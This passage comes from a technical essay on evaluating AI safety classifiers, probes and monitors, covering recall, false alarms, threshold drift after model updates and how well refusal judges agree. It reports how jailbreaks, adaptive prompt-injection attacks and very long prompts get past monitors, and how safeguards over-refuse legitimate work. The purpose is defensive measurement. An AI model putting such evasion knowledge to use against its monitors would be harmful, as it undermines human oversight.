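Here *m* is the number of wordings per request and ρ is the correlation between results on wordings of the same request. With five wordings and a correlation of 0.5, the 50 prompts give about as much information as 17 independent ones, and the interval is 68% to 97%. A developer who doesn't want to estimate ρ can resample whole requests, with all their wordings, and measure how much recall varies across the resamples.

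The problem is harder to spot when prompts share a technique instead of a topic. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports how often its models refuse a fixed set of adversarial prompts. Astra's refusal rate on cyber prompts is 91.5%, with a 95% interval of 88.4% to 94.4%. The reported intervals are about as wide as they would be with 350 to 400 independent prompts per category. But attacker models wrote the prompts, and an attacker that finds a technique that works on older models may well use it many times. If so, the true uncertainty is larger. As a useful precaution, OpenAI drew half of the prompts from an attacker that it had not used to generate training data.

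### Misses that nobody reviews

In the example of a million exchanges, the classifier flags 10,890, of which 900 are harmful. Reviewers who read every flag can work out the precision exactly, but they learn nothing about the 100 harmful exchanges among the 989,110 that the classifier passed. Their queue would look the same if the classifier had missed 10,000 harmful exchanges instead of 100, although recall would be 8% instead of 90%.

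To build a test set from real traffic, someone first has to find the harmful cases, and the easiest place to look is among those that a classifier has already flagged. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 describes using classifier-flagged cases, among other methods, to choose prompts for its tests of whether the model refuses cyber requests. That is reasonable for testing the model, but a set chosen this way would underestimate a classifier's miss rate because it would leave out many of the cases that similar classifiers miss.

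Harmful exchanges found without using the classifier give a less biased estimate of recall. If investigators following up outside tips find 50 harmful exchanges and the classifier had flagged 40 of them, recall is about 80%. This estimate is unbiased only if the investigators were no more likely to find flagged exchanges than unflagged ones. Investigators who start from accounts the classifier has already flagged don't meet that condition.

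### Sampling unflagged traffic by score

The direct solution is to review some of the unflagged traffic, but a simple random sample is inefficient. A random sample of 1,000 from the 989,110 unflagged exchanges would contain 0.1 misses on average, so reviewers would probably find none. Even then, by the rule of three, there could be up to 2,970 misses in all, so recall could be as low as 23%.

Sampling by score band is better, because most misses should have scores not far below the threshold. The developer divides unflagged traffic into bands, reviews a random sample from each, and multiplies each miss found by the number of exchanges it represents:

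estimated misses = Σ *N*_b × (misses found in band *b*) / *n*_b

Here *N*_b is the number of exchanges in the band and *n*_b is the number reviewed. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a team has time for 1,000 reviews.

| Score | Exchanges | Reviewed | Misses found | Each miss represents | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 9,110 | 500 | 4 | 18.2 | 73 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 80,000 | 300 | 0 | 267 | 0 |
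| Below 0.01 | 900,000 | 200 | 0 | 4,500 | 0 |

The estimate is 73 misses, which gives a recall of 900/973, or 92%. This is close to the true 90%.

Now suppose that one of the 200 exchanges in the lowest band is labeled harmful. It represents 4,500 others, so the estimate jumps to 4,573 misses and recall falls from 92% to 16%. The 95% interval for that band alone runs from about 110 misses to about 25,000, so recall could be anywhere from 83% to 3%. The team should first check the label, since a reviewer's mistake would change the estimate as much as a real miss. If the label is right, the team should review many more exchanges from that band before reporting any figure.

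The first result, no misses among 200 items reviewed from the lowest band, is still consistent with up to 13,500 misses in that band. Lowering that bound to 100 would require reviewing 27,000 items and finding no misses.

It is therefore a mistake to concentrate nearly all the reviews just below the threshold. The estimate varies least when the number of reviews in each band is proportional to *N*_b × √(*q*_b(1 − *q*_b)), where *q*_b is the share of the band that is harmful. If the 100 true misses are split 70, 20 and 10 between the three bands, about 590 of the 1,000 reviews should go to the lowest band, even though it contains only 10 of the misses. This allocation has a standard error of about 160 misses, compared with 315 for simple random sampling, but that is still larger than the number of misses being estimated, so 1,000 reviews are too few for a harm this rare.

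The method also needs scores that vary among unflagged cases. If a reasoning guard gives nearly all of them a score of 0, they can't be usefully divided into bands by score. A second classifier could then supply the scores, preferably one that makes different mistakes from the guard.

Developers sometimes estimate how often rare events occur across all traffic. In its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI uses the observed distribution of conversations with an earlier model to estimate that 99.9534% of the new model's outputs won't violate its harassment policy. That implies about 466 violations per million outputs, before any other safeguard acts. Estimating a rate this low to within a tenth of its value takes about 384 violations, and finding that many would require labelling more than 800,000 randomly chosen outputs. OpenAI's estimate describes the model, not a classifier, but a developer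 would need a similar estimate to supply the base rate in the formulas below.

### What a flag rate says

The flag rate is the one figure that a developer can measure on live traffic without any labels. With π for the base rate, it is the sum of the two shares of traffic in the earlier formula for precision, correct flags and false alarms:

flag rate = π × recall + (1 − π) × FPR

Cunningham and colleagues ran the final version of their Constitutional Classifiers++ system in shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. In a shadow deployment, a classifier runs on real traffic but its outputs have no effect on users. The flag rate was 0.05%, so the FPR can't be more than 0.05% / (1 − π), where π is the fraction of traffic that is harmful. Even if 1% of the traffic is harmful, this limit is only 0.0505%.

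The flag rate alone does not determine recall. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, a flag rate of 0.05% is consistent with a recall of zero and a false positive rate of 0.050%, or with a recall of 100% and a false positive rate of 0.040%. Flagging one exchange in 2,000 at random would produce the same flag rate.

Reviewing only the flagged exchanges can't establish either recall or the base rate, π. If the system flagged 500 exchanges per million and reviewers found that 10% of the flags were correct, it would be catching 50 harmful exchanges per million, which is π × recall. That could mean a base rate of 50 per million with perfect recall, or a base rate of 500 per million with 10% recall. Only a sample of unflagged traffic or an outside estimate of the base rate can distinguish these cases.

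Flag rates also change with the traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of an earlier system, a single classifier that reads each reply together with its prompt, to flag 0.1% of WildChat, but it flagged only 0.038% of production traffic. They compare the new system's rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its original system in 2025, a reduction of almost nine tenths. The reduction is only about a third when measured against their own reimplementation of the original design, which flagged 0.073%, and two of the intermediate systems had lower rates than the new one. The systems guarded different models, so some of these differences may come from the users.

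### Counting vulnerabilities instead

Cunningham and colleagues measured robustness by paying people to try to break the systems, a practice called red-teaming. Participants looked for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A method worked on a question if the answer met at least half as many points on a marking scheme as an unprotected model's answer did. A method that worked on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability. The main measure was the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries.

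Counts this small should also be reported with intervals. If vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. The exact 95% interval for the expected number is 6.9 to 22.2 for 13 observed vulnerabilities and 0.03 to 5.6 for one. Dividing these limits by the number of queries gives the intervals below.

| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Per million queries | 95% interval |
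|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation, separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Final system, with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

Cunningham and colleagues report that the final system has the lowest rate, but the counts don't establish that it is more robust than any of the others. At the last generation's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Allowing for uncertainty in that rate raises the 12% to 15%. The same test gives 25% for the single exchange classifier and 11% for the two-stage cascade, so neither differs clearly from the last generation either.

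Together, the three newer systems had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. The last generation's rate was 2.3 times as high, with a 95% interval for the ratio of 0.9 to 6.5. The newer designs are therefore likely to be better as a group, but the difference falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level. There is no evidence of a difference among the three. At its present rate, the final system would have had three or four vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, compared with the last generation's 13, which would have been just about enough to show an improvement.

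These intervals are probably too narrow. A red-teamer sends many related queries while developing a method, so the queries, like reworded prompts, are not independent. Several vulnerabilities may also have come from the same person.

The campaigns also differed in other ways. For the last two systems, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave participants test questions with their marking schemes. Better-informed and better-paid attackers should find more, which would make the newer systems look worse than they are. But participants also no longer needed credits to send queries, which might have led them to send more per attempt and so lowered the rate. To exclude people who were not really red-teaming, the query count includes only users for whom the classifier refused more than 5% of queries, so the denominator depends partly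 on the classifier under test.

Finding no failures is also weaker evidence than it seems. No participant in the bounty programme found a method that got detailed answers to all eight questions against the two-stage cascade. Expert red-teamers outside the programme later found one, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

Cunningham and colleagues also ran classifiers on about 7,000 stored exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the best stand-alone probe. If the exchanges were independent, the interval would be 1.2% to 1.7%, but far fewer than 7,000 people wrote them, so it is probably wider. The 1.4% is not one minus recall, because an attack succeeds only if the model gives a harmful answer and the classifier fails to flag it. Attacks that drew no harmful answer therefore count as successes for the classifier. Calculating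 recall would require the number of exchanges that contained a harmful answer.

### What OpenAI publishes about its monitors

OpenAI has published more about recall, and less about false alarms, than Anthropic has in Constitutional Classifiers++. In 2025, OpenAI reported recall and precision for each stage of ChatGPT agent's biology monitor. The GPT-5.5 system card describes a two-stage cyber monitor without giving error rates.

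OpenAI's July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 again reports recall, this time for the two stages working together. It gives figures for the user's prompt, the model's reply and overall.

| | Prompt | Reply | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cyber | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

If "overall" means that the monitor flagged either the prompt or the reply, and if all three figures come from the same conversations, the table shows how much the two checks overlap. In biology, the monitor missed 10.3% of the replies but 5.2% of the conversations, so checking the prompt caught about half of the cases it would otherwise have missed. In cyber, it missed 20.2% of the replies and 19.4% of the conversations, so checking the prompt added almost nothing. If the two cyber checks had made independent mistakes, overall recall would have been about 95%.

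OpenAI doesn't give the number of test cases, the precision or the FPR with these figures. With 100 cases, the interval for the cyber figure would be about 72% to 87%, but with 1,000 it would narrow to 78% to 83%.

The make-up of the set matters at least as much. It mixes borderline or plausibly high-risk cases from production traffic, conversations supplied by OpenAI's investigators, and synthetic examples of behaviour that OpenAI hasn't seen in production. Experts checked the cases, but the card doesn't give a breakdown by source. If the monitor caught 90% of the synthetic cases and 60% of the real ones, its recall would be 75% on an even mix and 84% on a set that was four-fifths synthetic. An outsider also can't tell how OpenAI found the production cases. If an earlier monitor picked them out, they will be easier than average for a similar monitor to catch.

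The card also reports an "early" recall of 93.5% for biology, measured on key prompts that red-teamers wrote while attempting six new tasks. These tasks stand in for more advanced threats than those OpenAI's current safeguards are mainly designed for.

OpenAI explains that its public account leaves out details that could help attackers. That is a good reason for not listing the categories with the worst recall, but a much weaker one for omitting the number of cases or the flag rate on ordinary traffic, since neither would tell an attacker what to try. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns users that the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra may occasionally slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, but it gives no frequency. The same announcement repeats the 91.5% refusal rate on cyber jailbreaks, which measures how often the model itself refuses but could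 easily be mistaken for a classifier's recall.

The best outside evidence comes from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested Astra with its safeguards on. OpenAI reports that the protected system refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, had refused 66.2% and allowed 99%. Recall therefore rose, but so did the FPR, from 1% to 4.7%. Both points could lie on the same ROC curve, in which case Astra's safeguards would be stricter but no better at telling harmful requests from benign ones. Comparing the two systems' recall at the same FPR would show whether this is the case.

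These figures cover both refusals by the model and blocks by the monitor, so they don't isolate the classifiers. Some outside tests leave the classifiers out. For the capability results in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI's biological content filters were off so that the testers could see what the model could do.

OpenAI argues that a monitor with 80.6% recall can still hinder cyber attacks, because serious harm would take dozens or hundreds of turns and the effort required rises steeply if each turn needs its own jailbreak. If the monitor's misses were independent, it would miss all of five dangerous turns in a row only about three times in 10,000. But the misses are not independent when an attacker has a method that works repeatedly. The UK's AI Security Institute found such methods for cyber requests in every round of testing on GPT-5.6, often within hours,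 and some worked throughout long tasks. The testers could see the monitor's reasoning and verdicts, which real attackers can't, and OpenAI says it has worked to fix the specific methods they reported. The institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak for Astra that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts they made, so we can't use the rule of three to estimate an upper limit on the jailbreak rate.

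## Thresholds after the inputs or the model change

A measured FPR or recall holds for one threshold, one kind of traffic and one version of the model. Developers often set a threshold once and keep it, while users start asking for different things and new models replace old ones. Either change can shift the scores, so a classifier that still ranks exchanges well may flag far too many or too few of them.

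### How a small shift multiplies false alarms

Suppose that a probe's benign scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.326 then gives an FPR of 1%. If harmful scores are also normal, with the same standard deviation and a mean of 3, recall is 75%. The table shows how FPR and recall change if every score moves by the same amount and the threshold stays fixed.

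| Change in every score | FPR | Recall | False alarms per million exchanges | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.04% | 37% | 440 | 0.983 |
| −0.5 | 0.24% | 57% | 2,400 | 0.983 |
| None | 1% | 75% | 10,000 | 0.983 |
| +0.5 | 3.4% | 88% | 34,000 | 0.983 |
| +1 | 9.2% | 95% | 92,000 | 0.983 |

AUROC doesn't change, because the order of the scores is the same in every row. But a rise of half a standard deviation in the scores more than triples the false alarms, because the threshold is in the thin tail of the benign scores, where a small shift greatly increases the share above it. The relative increase is larger for stricter limits. The same rise multiplies the FPR by 2.5 if the limit was 5%, by 3.4 if it was 1% and by 4.8 if it was 0.1%.

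A change in spread has a similar effect. Multiplying every score by 1.2 raises the FPR from 1% to 2.6%, again without changing AUROC.

A drop in only the harmful scores does damage the ranking. If their mean falls from 3 to 1, the FPR is still 1%, but recall drops to 9.2% and AUROC to 0.76. A developer who monitors only benign traffic would not notice the change, and lowering the threshold to restore the old recall would cause many more false alarms.

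### Replacing the model under a probe

A probe reads the activations of the model it monitors, so a new version of that model changes the probe's input even if users type the same prompts. When a separate guard model classifies prompts, its input doesn't depend on the monitored model, but the guard model's developer may replace it. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* announced a model with scores newly calibrated to reflect the likelihood of each harm, so anyone who had tuned a threshold to the old scores would have had to check it again.

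Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, then froze the probes and tested them after twelve kinds of update to the models. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a big drop, and an AUROC below 0.70 as an operational failure. Big drops occurred in only 1.9% of cases after quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely, but in 43% to 54% of cases after fine-tuning, which trains the model further. Probes for private information degraded most. For harmfulness probes, the median fall in AUROC was only 0.024, but the median fall in recall at a 1% FPR was ten percentage points.

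Duan didn't report how the old threshold performs after an update, but Shire and Kim (2026) measured this in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of benign ones, and then ran the same prompts through a later public version of the model. They did this in 18 settings covering 16 updates, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. Five of the results are below.

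| Update | FPR after ÷ FPR before | Recall before / after | AUROC before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% / 79.1% | 0.917 / 0.911 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% / 57.0% | 0.916 / 0.916 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.3 | 77.3% / 83.9% | 0.981 / 0.981 |
| OLMo-2-7B, last step of post-training | 1.06 | 83.1% / 83.5% | 0.986 / 0.986 |
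| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% / 36.5% | 0.978 / 0.973 |

(A base model only continues text, while an instruct model has had further training to follow instructions.)

The first row shows the largest rise in FPR, from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC fell by 0.0058, its largest change in any of the 18 settings. (The ratio in the table is an average over 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts, so it isn't exactly 15.12 / 1.01.) Recall rose too, as it did in all ten settings where the FPR at least doubled, so the harm was to legitimate users, who faced more false alarms. On XSTest, a set of safe prompts that sound unsafe, a probe at a nearby layer of the same model went from flagging 5% of the prompts to 48%. The last row shows the opposite failure, in which false alarms almost disappeared but the probe lost half its recall.

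Shire and Kim ran the study in two phases. The FPR at least doubled in eight of nine settings in the first phase, but in only two of nine in the second, where it also fell by at least half in one. Most first-phase updates turned a base model into an instruct model, while the second phase mostly covered updates to models that already followed instructions. Shire and Kim warn against concluding that the first kind of update is more dangerous, because they also changed the prompt format between phases. They fed prompts to the models as raw text in the first phase and used each instruct model's chat format in the second, so either the format or the kind of update could explain the difference. They also used a rule fixed in advance to choose the updates in the second phase, but not in the first. Three second-phase settings changed category when they took the activations from only the last position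 of the prompt.

The size of an update does not reliably predict how much error it causes. Shire and Kim fine-tuned one Mistral model and found larger errors after 25 training steps than after 100 or 400. Training on safety data moved the FPR several times further from its target than training on general instructions did. Each result comes from a single training run, so the differences may be partly due to chance.

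### Checking without new labels

A developer who re-measured AUROC after each of these updates would have found nothing wrong, because none of the 18 settings met either of Duan's criteria. Shire and Kim also made a larger comparison of 156 settings, using probes at many layers of the first-phase models. They counted a setting as damaged if its FPR had at least doubled or fallen by at least half. About two thirds of the settings were damaged, and the AUROC check detected 1.9% of those.

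Their alternative uses only the benign prompts that set the threshold. The developer runs them through the new model, fits a normal distribution using the mean and standard deviation of the new scores, and estimates the FPR as the share of that distribution above the old threshold. In the earlier example, if the mean rose to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 1.1, the old threshold would be (2.326 − 0.5) / 1.1 = 1.66 standard deviations above the new mean. The estimated FPR would be 4.8%, nearly five times the target.

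| Check | Damaged settings caught | Undamaged settings cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Duan's criteria on AUROC | 1.9% | 100% |
| FPR estimated from mean and spread | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Stored benign prompts above the threshold, counted | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| General test for any change in the scores (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) | 96.6% | 54.3% |

Counting the flagged prompts directly works about as well as the estimate and needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The count is still imprecise, because 1% of 1,000 prompts is only ten, and another sample could easily give six or fifteen by chance.

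These percentages have no confidence intervals, and the 156 settings are far from independent because they come from only nine combinations of update and dataset. The check is also a classifier, so the share of its alarms that are false depends on how often updates do damage. If only one update in ten did damage, half of the alarms would be false at the same detection and false-alarm rates. That matters little here, since a false alarm only leads the developer to look more closely and doesn't block anyone.

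### Resetting the threshold

If the rate has changed, the developer can use the same stored prompts to set a new threshold. With 1,000 prompts and a limit of 1%, the new threshold is the tenth-highest score under the new model. In the normal example, if every score rises by 1, the threshold moves from 2.326 to 3.326, which restores the FPR of 1% and the recall of 75%.

In Shire and Kim's first phase, resetting the threshold brought the FPR, averaged over many random splits, to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine settings. But a developer resets the threshold only once, and with 1,000 prompts the true FPR could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%.

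Resetting the threshold doesn't necessarily restore the old recall. After the Mistral update with the largest rise, recall at the new threshold was 35.1%, down from 39.6% before the update. The 79.1% recall in the table was reached only at an FPR of 15%.

The stored prompts must also resemble the traffic on which the limit is supposed to hold. Using unlabelled live traffic instead, and keeping the share of flagged exchanges constant, is risky. When Shire and Kim raised the harmful share of the traffic from 1% to 5%, this method cut recall to between 21% and 32%. Because the number of flags was fixed, the extra harmful prompts pushed the threshold up and made the classifier more lenient.

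Duan recommends another repair, realignment, which maps the new activations back towards the old ones before the probe reads them. Judged by AUROC, it repaired all 111 damaged cases Duan tried it on. But Shire and Kim found that realignment left the FPR wrong by a factor of more than 1.5 in all nine first-phase settings with one way of fitting the map, and in six of the nine with another. A developer who realigns a probe therefore still has to measure the FPR at the threshold.

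### Splitting a test by kind of input

The inputs can change while the model stays the same. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three public detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in an email or document that an AI system will read. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary benign prompts and then kept it fixed. The miss rate (one minus recall) ranged from 1% to 97% across different kinds of attack. The missed attacks scored close to zero, so a slightly lower threshold would have caught few of them. Resetting the threshold on benign prompts can't fix this, because the problem is that the attacks score too low.

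A developer can find such failures by testing each kind of input separately, as Kramár and colleagues did for the Gemini probes that detect requests for help with cyber attacks. They measured the FPR on four kinds of benign input and the miss rate on five kinds of attack. The "hard" benign inputs, such as a request to explain how a past breach worked, look like attacks but are legitimate.

The researchers chose each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted error on validation data. Misses had a weight of 5, false alarms on hard benign cases a weight of 2, and false alarms on ordinary traffic ("over-triggering") a weight of 50. One extra percentage point of over-triggering therefore counted as much as ten extra points of misses. The validation data contained only short prompts, so the long and multi-turn tests show how well a threshold chosen on short prompts works on other inputs.

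The same formula gives the overall error on the test data. The published totals match if one first averages the rates within each of the three types:

weighted error = (5 × mean miss rate + 2 × mean hard-case FPR + 50 × mean over-triggering FPR) / 57

| | Linear probe | Attention probe | MultiMax probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR, short ordinary prompts | 1.05% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
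| FPR, long ordinary prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 7.8% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| FPR, short hard cases | 11.4% | 10.1% | 4.7% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| FPR, multi-turn hard cases | 8.2% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Missed, short attacks | 13.7% | 10.0% | 15.3% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed, long attacks | 99.1% | 87.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed, multi-turn attacks | 63.3% | 35.9% | 30.5% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed, known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 5.2% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
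| Missed, attacks rewritten by a model | 47.6% | 43.4% | 44.8% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Weighted error | 6.18% | 3.53% | 5.35% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The long prompts contain whole code repositories and run to about 900,000 tokens. The linear probe averages its scores over all the tokens, so a short harmful request barely affects the result. The attention probe gives more weight to tokens that seem relevant, but hundreds of thousands of irrelevant ones still outweigh the request. The MultiMax probe uses the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average, which finds the request but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. If each token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a false alarm, a benign prompt of 900,000 tokens would trigger the probe 59% of the time. The selected probe averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It did reasonably well on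 both long tests.

A pooled figure would hide most of this. The attention probe missed 88% of the long attacks, yet its weighted error is less than one percentage point above the selected probe's and well below that of the MultiMax probe, which missed almost none. Earlier in the project, Kramár and colleagues gave misses a weight of 1 instead of 5. Under those earlier weights, the attention probe missed 92% of the long attacks and still tied with a prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a weighted error of 0.94%. The researchers changed the weights because the earlier ones led to very high miss rates.

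Pooled recall is even worse. By the counts in their appendix, 17,108 of about 20,500 test attacks are known jailbreaks, which the attention probe rarely missed. Its recall over all the attacks would be 89%. (The published rates suggest that the long set was smaller than the appendix says, which would raise the pooled recall to about 95%.)

The weighted error is also a poor guide to how often each failure would occur in practice. Long ordinary prompts affect it as much as short ones, although prompts of 900,000 tokens are presumably much rarer. With the separate rates, a developer can calculate the number of errors for any mix of traffic.

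Kramár and colleagues show 95% intervals for the weighted error in their charts, and most of the intervals overlap in the comparison of combined systems. For a prompted language model, the interval reflects the limited number of test cases, and their formula gives about 0.3 percentage points either way for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For a probe, it reflects randomness in training, because they trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the probe with the lowest validation error. When they simulated repeating this process, the selected probe beat the plain attention probe more than 99.6% of the time, but it beat a probe designed by AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to improve programs, only 51% of the time.

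The separate rates have no published intervals, although some are very uncertain. The rates for multi-turn hard cases are all multiples of 1/61, so that set probably contains 61 conversations. The selected probe's 11.5% would then be seven false alarms, with an interval of 6% to 22%. The attention probe's failure on long attacks is much too large to be due to chance. The miss rates on those attacks are consistent with a set of 231 prompts, which would give intervals of 83% to 91% for the attention probe and 1.5% to 6% for the selected probe.

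### Attackers who adapt

An attacker tries techniques until one works and then keeps using it, rather than picking at random from a fixed set of past attacks. Suppose a test set has ten equally common techniques, and a classifier catches 99% of attacks that use any of the first nine and 10% of those that use the tenth. Its recall is 90%, but an attacker who discovers the tenth technique will get through nine times in ten.

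*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed attacks on a range of prompt injection defences with adaptive ones, in which the attacker can watch the results and revise the attack. On Qwen3-4B, the strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, while adaptive attacks succeeded 41.8% of the time. The gap on a Llama model was 11.5 percentage points. Some of the defences that did best against fixed attacks let through as many as half of the adaptive ones, so a fixed test can rank defences in the wrong order.

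Tests with live attackers can have the same limitation. Anthropic cautions that the red-teamers in one of its studies of low-compute probes didn't know about the classifiers or have access to them. The study therefore couldn't measure how well the classifiers resist someone trying to evade them.

Kramár and colleagues also tested an attacker that could learn from feedback. A language model had ten attempts at each request and was told after each one whether it had evaded the monitor and drawn a harmful reply. It did no better than repeating its first attempt ten times, so they used single attempts for the final test set. The selected probe's 42.5% miss rate on rewritten attacks is therefore also a result on fixed attacks. The lack of improvement may reflect the attacker's limits more than the probe's strength, and they don't claim that their methods do much to stop adaptive attacks. Repeated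 attempts are effective even without learning. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 89% of the time.

Developers can still usefully report recall on a fixed set, which shows whether a new version has become worse at catching known attacks, provided that the report says when the attacks were collected and against which system. Recall for each technique, including some left out of training, is more informative than the average, and the lowest figure matters most. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a score can rank harmful requests above benign ones and still give successful jailbreaks lower scores than failed ones. This is another reason to follow Karne's advice and measure recall on requests that the model would answer.

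When attackers adapt, evaluations have to report their effort as well as their success. Readers can interpret a result such as "no success in 500 hours" only if they also know how many attackers took part, how skilled the attackers were, what they knew about the classifier and whether they could see its decisions. The FPR needs fewer of these details because people with ordinary requests aren't trying to trigger the classifier, but it also has to be measured again whenever the traffic or the model changes.

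## Classifiers that measure refusal and dangerous capability

A judge labels replies without blocking them, and its labels are used to calculate a rate, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses or the share of attempts at a dangerous task that succeed. This rate depends on the judge as well as the model, though readers tend to treat it as a fact about the model alone. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, gave eight judges the same 900 replies to jailbreak prompts. The share each judge marked as harmful compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%.

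### From stock phrases to trained judges

The oldest refusal judges count a reply as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase, such as an opening "I'm sorry", and as a successful attack otherwise. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) describes how some researchers then borrowed toxicity classifiers, which can flag an abusive reply that doesn't answer the request and miss a dangerous answer that is polite. Later researchers trained classifiers for the purpose or prompted general language models to act as judges.

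HarmBench (2024) trained a classifier, built on Llama 2 13B, to judge whether a reply is an instance of a described harmful behaviour. StrongREJECT (2024) instead gives a language model a rubric. Refusals score zero, and the model rates every other reply for how specific and convincing it is. A newer judge, JADES, splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores the reply on each.

*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) explains why refusal and harm need separate labels. If a user asks how to kill a Python process (stop a program), a model may answer or wrongly refuse. Both replies are harmless, so a harm classifier can't tell them apart. On a test of refusal detection, Llama Guard 2 had an F1 of 64.1 when "safe" counted as a refusal, and a keyword list had 71.0. The WildGuard classifier, which has a separate output for refusal, reached 92.8, and a prompted GPT-4 reached 98.1.

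### Replies that don't fit a yes-or-no label

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) labels replies by hand as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. Full compliance is any direct attempt to answer, however inaccurate. Full refusal includes replies that offer only a safe alternative, such as decorating a piñata instead of smashing it. Partial refusal covers mixtures, such as a reply that first refuses and then answers. With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the 250 safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. A yes-or-no classifier would report a refusal rate of 38% or 59.6%, depending on whether it counted partial refusals as refusals.

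Refusal rates can also depend on whether safe alternatives count as refusals. In Bin Safi's study, some replies to requests for a way to steal card data explained how to protect it. Counting these replies as evasive rather than as refusals raised one judge's non-refusal rate by 8.9 percentage points.

A third problem is incompetent compliance, where the model agrees to help but gives useless instructions. Röttger and colleagues would count this as compliance, while StrongREJECT would give it a low score. Both choices are reasonable, because the first measures the model's willingness and the second measures what an attacker gains. But if a new model refuses as often as the old one and is more competent, its attack success rate under StrongREJECT will be higher.

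Adding classes to a rubric doesn't help if the judge can't apply them correctly. Bin Safi's rubric had four: refusal, evasion, compliance and gibberish. Three judges with 8 or 9 billion parameters labelled most of the compliant replies as evasion. The rubric described evasion as retreating into fiction, educational overviews or disclaimers without harmful detail, and several of the attacks asked for harmful detail in those same styles. The reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled 26 replies to fictional prompts as compliant, and two of the small judges labelled none of those 26 as compliant. Reporting how often each judge used each class would reveal this problem without human labels.

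### Agreement with human labels

*HarmBench* reports that its classifier agreed with human labels on 93.2% of replies and made 41 errors, which implies about 600 labelled replies. (The figures for its second classifier, 88.6% and 51 errors, don't fit a set of that size.)

Mu compared six judges with human labels on two collections, counting partial success as success. On the first, which has 400 replies, JADES agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time, StrongREJECT 89.5% and the HarmBench classifier 88.3%. On the second, which has 330 replies and leaves out refusals, JADES agreed 95.2% of the time and StrongREJECT 93.0%. The JADES team also built the first collection, so JADES's lead on the second is better evidence of its accuracy. Mu ran StrongREJECT's rubric on the same language model as the other prompted judges, so the StrongREJECT results don't apply to its released scoring model.

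Judges can disagree widely on newer models. *MultiBreak* (2026), a set of multi-turn jailbreaks, used two recent guard models as judges, and their attack success rates for the same two target models differed by about 30%.

Human labels vary too. For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), nine reviewers labelled the same 40 replies. Their reliability was 0.88 for the final verdict but only 0.54 for its first component, whether the reply legitimised the harm, and 0.63 for its second, whether the reply enabled the harm. One reviewer then labelled the rest of the 859 replies. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), which compares eight judges, also uses one annotator and treats those labels as one explicit reference instead of the truth.

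### Cohen's kappa

If most replies are refusals, two labellers will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

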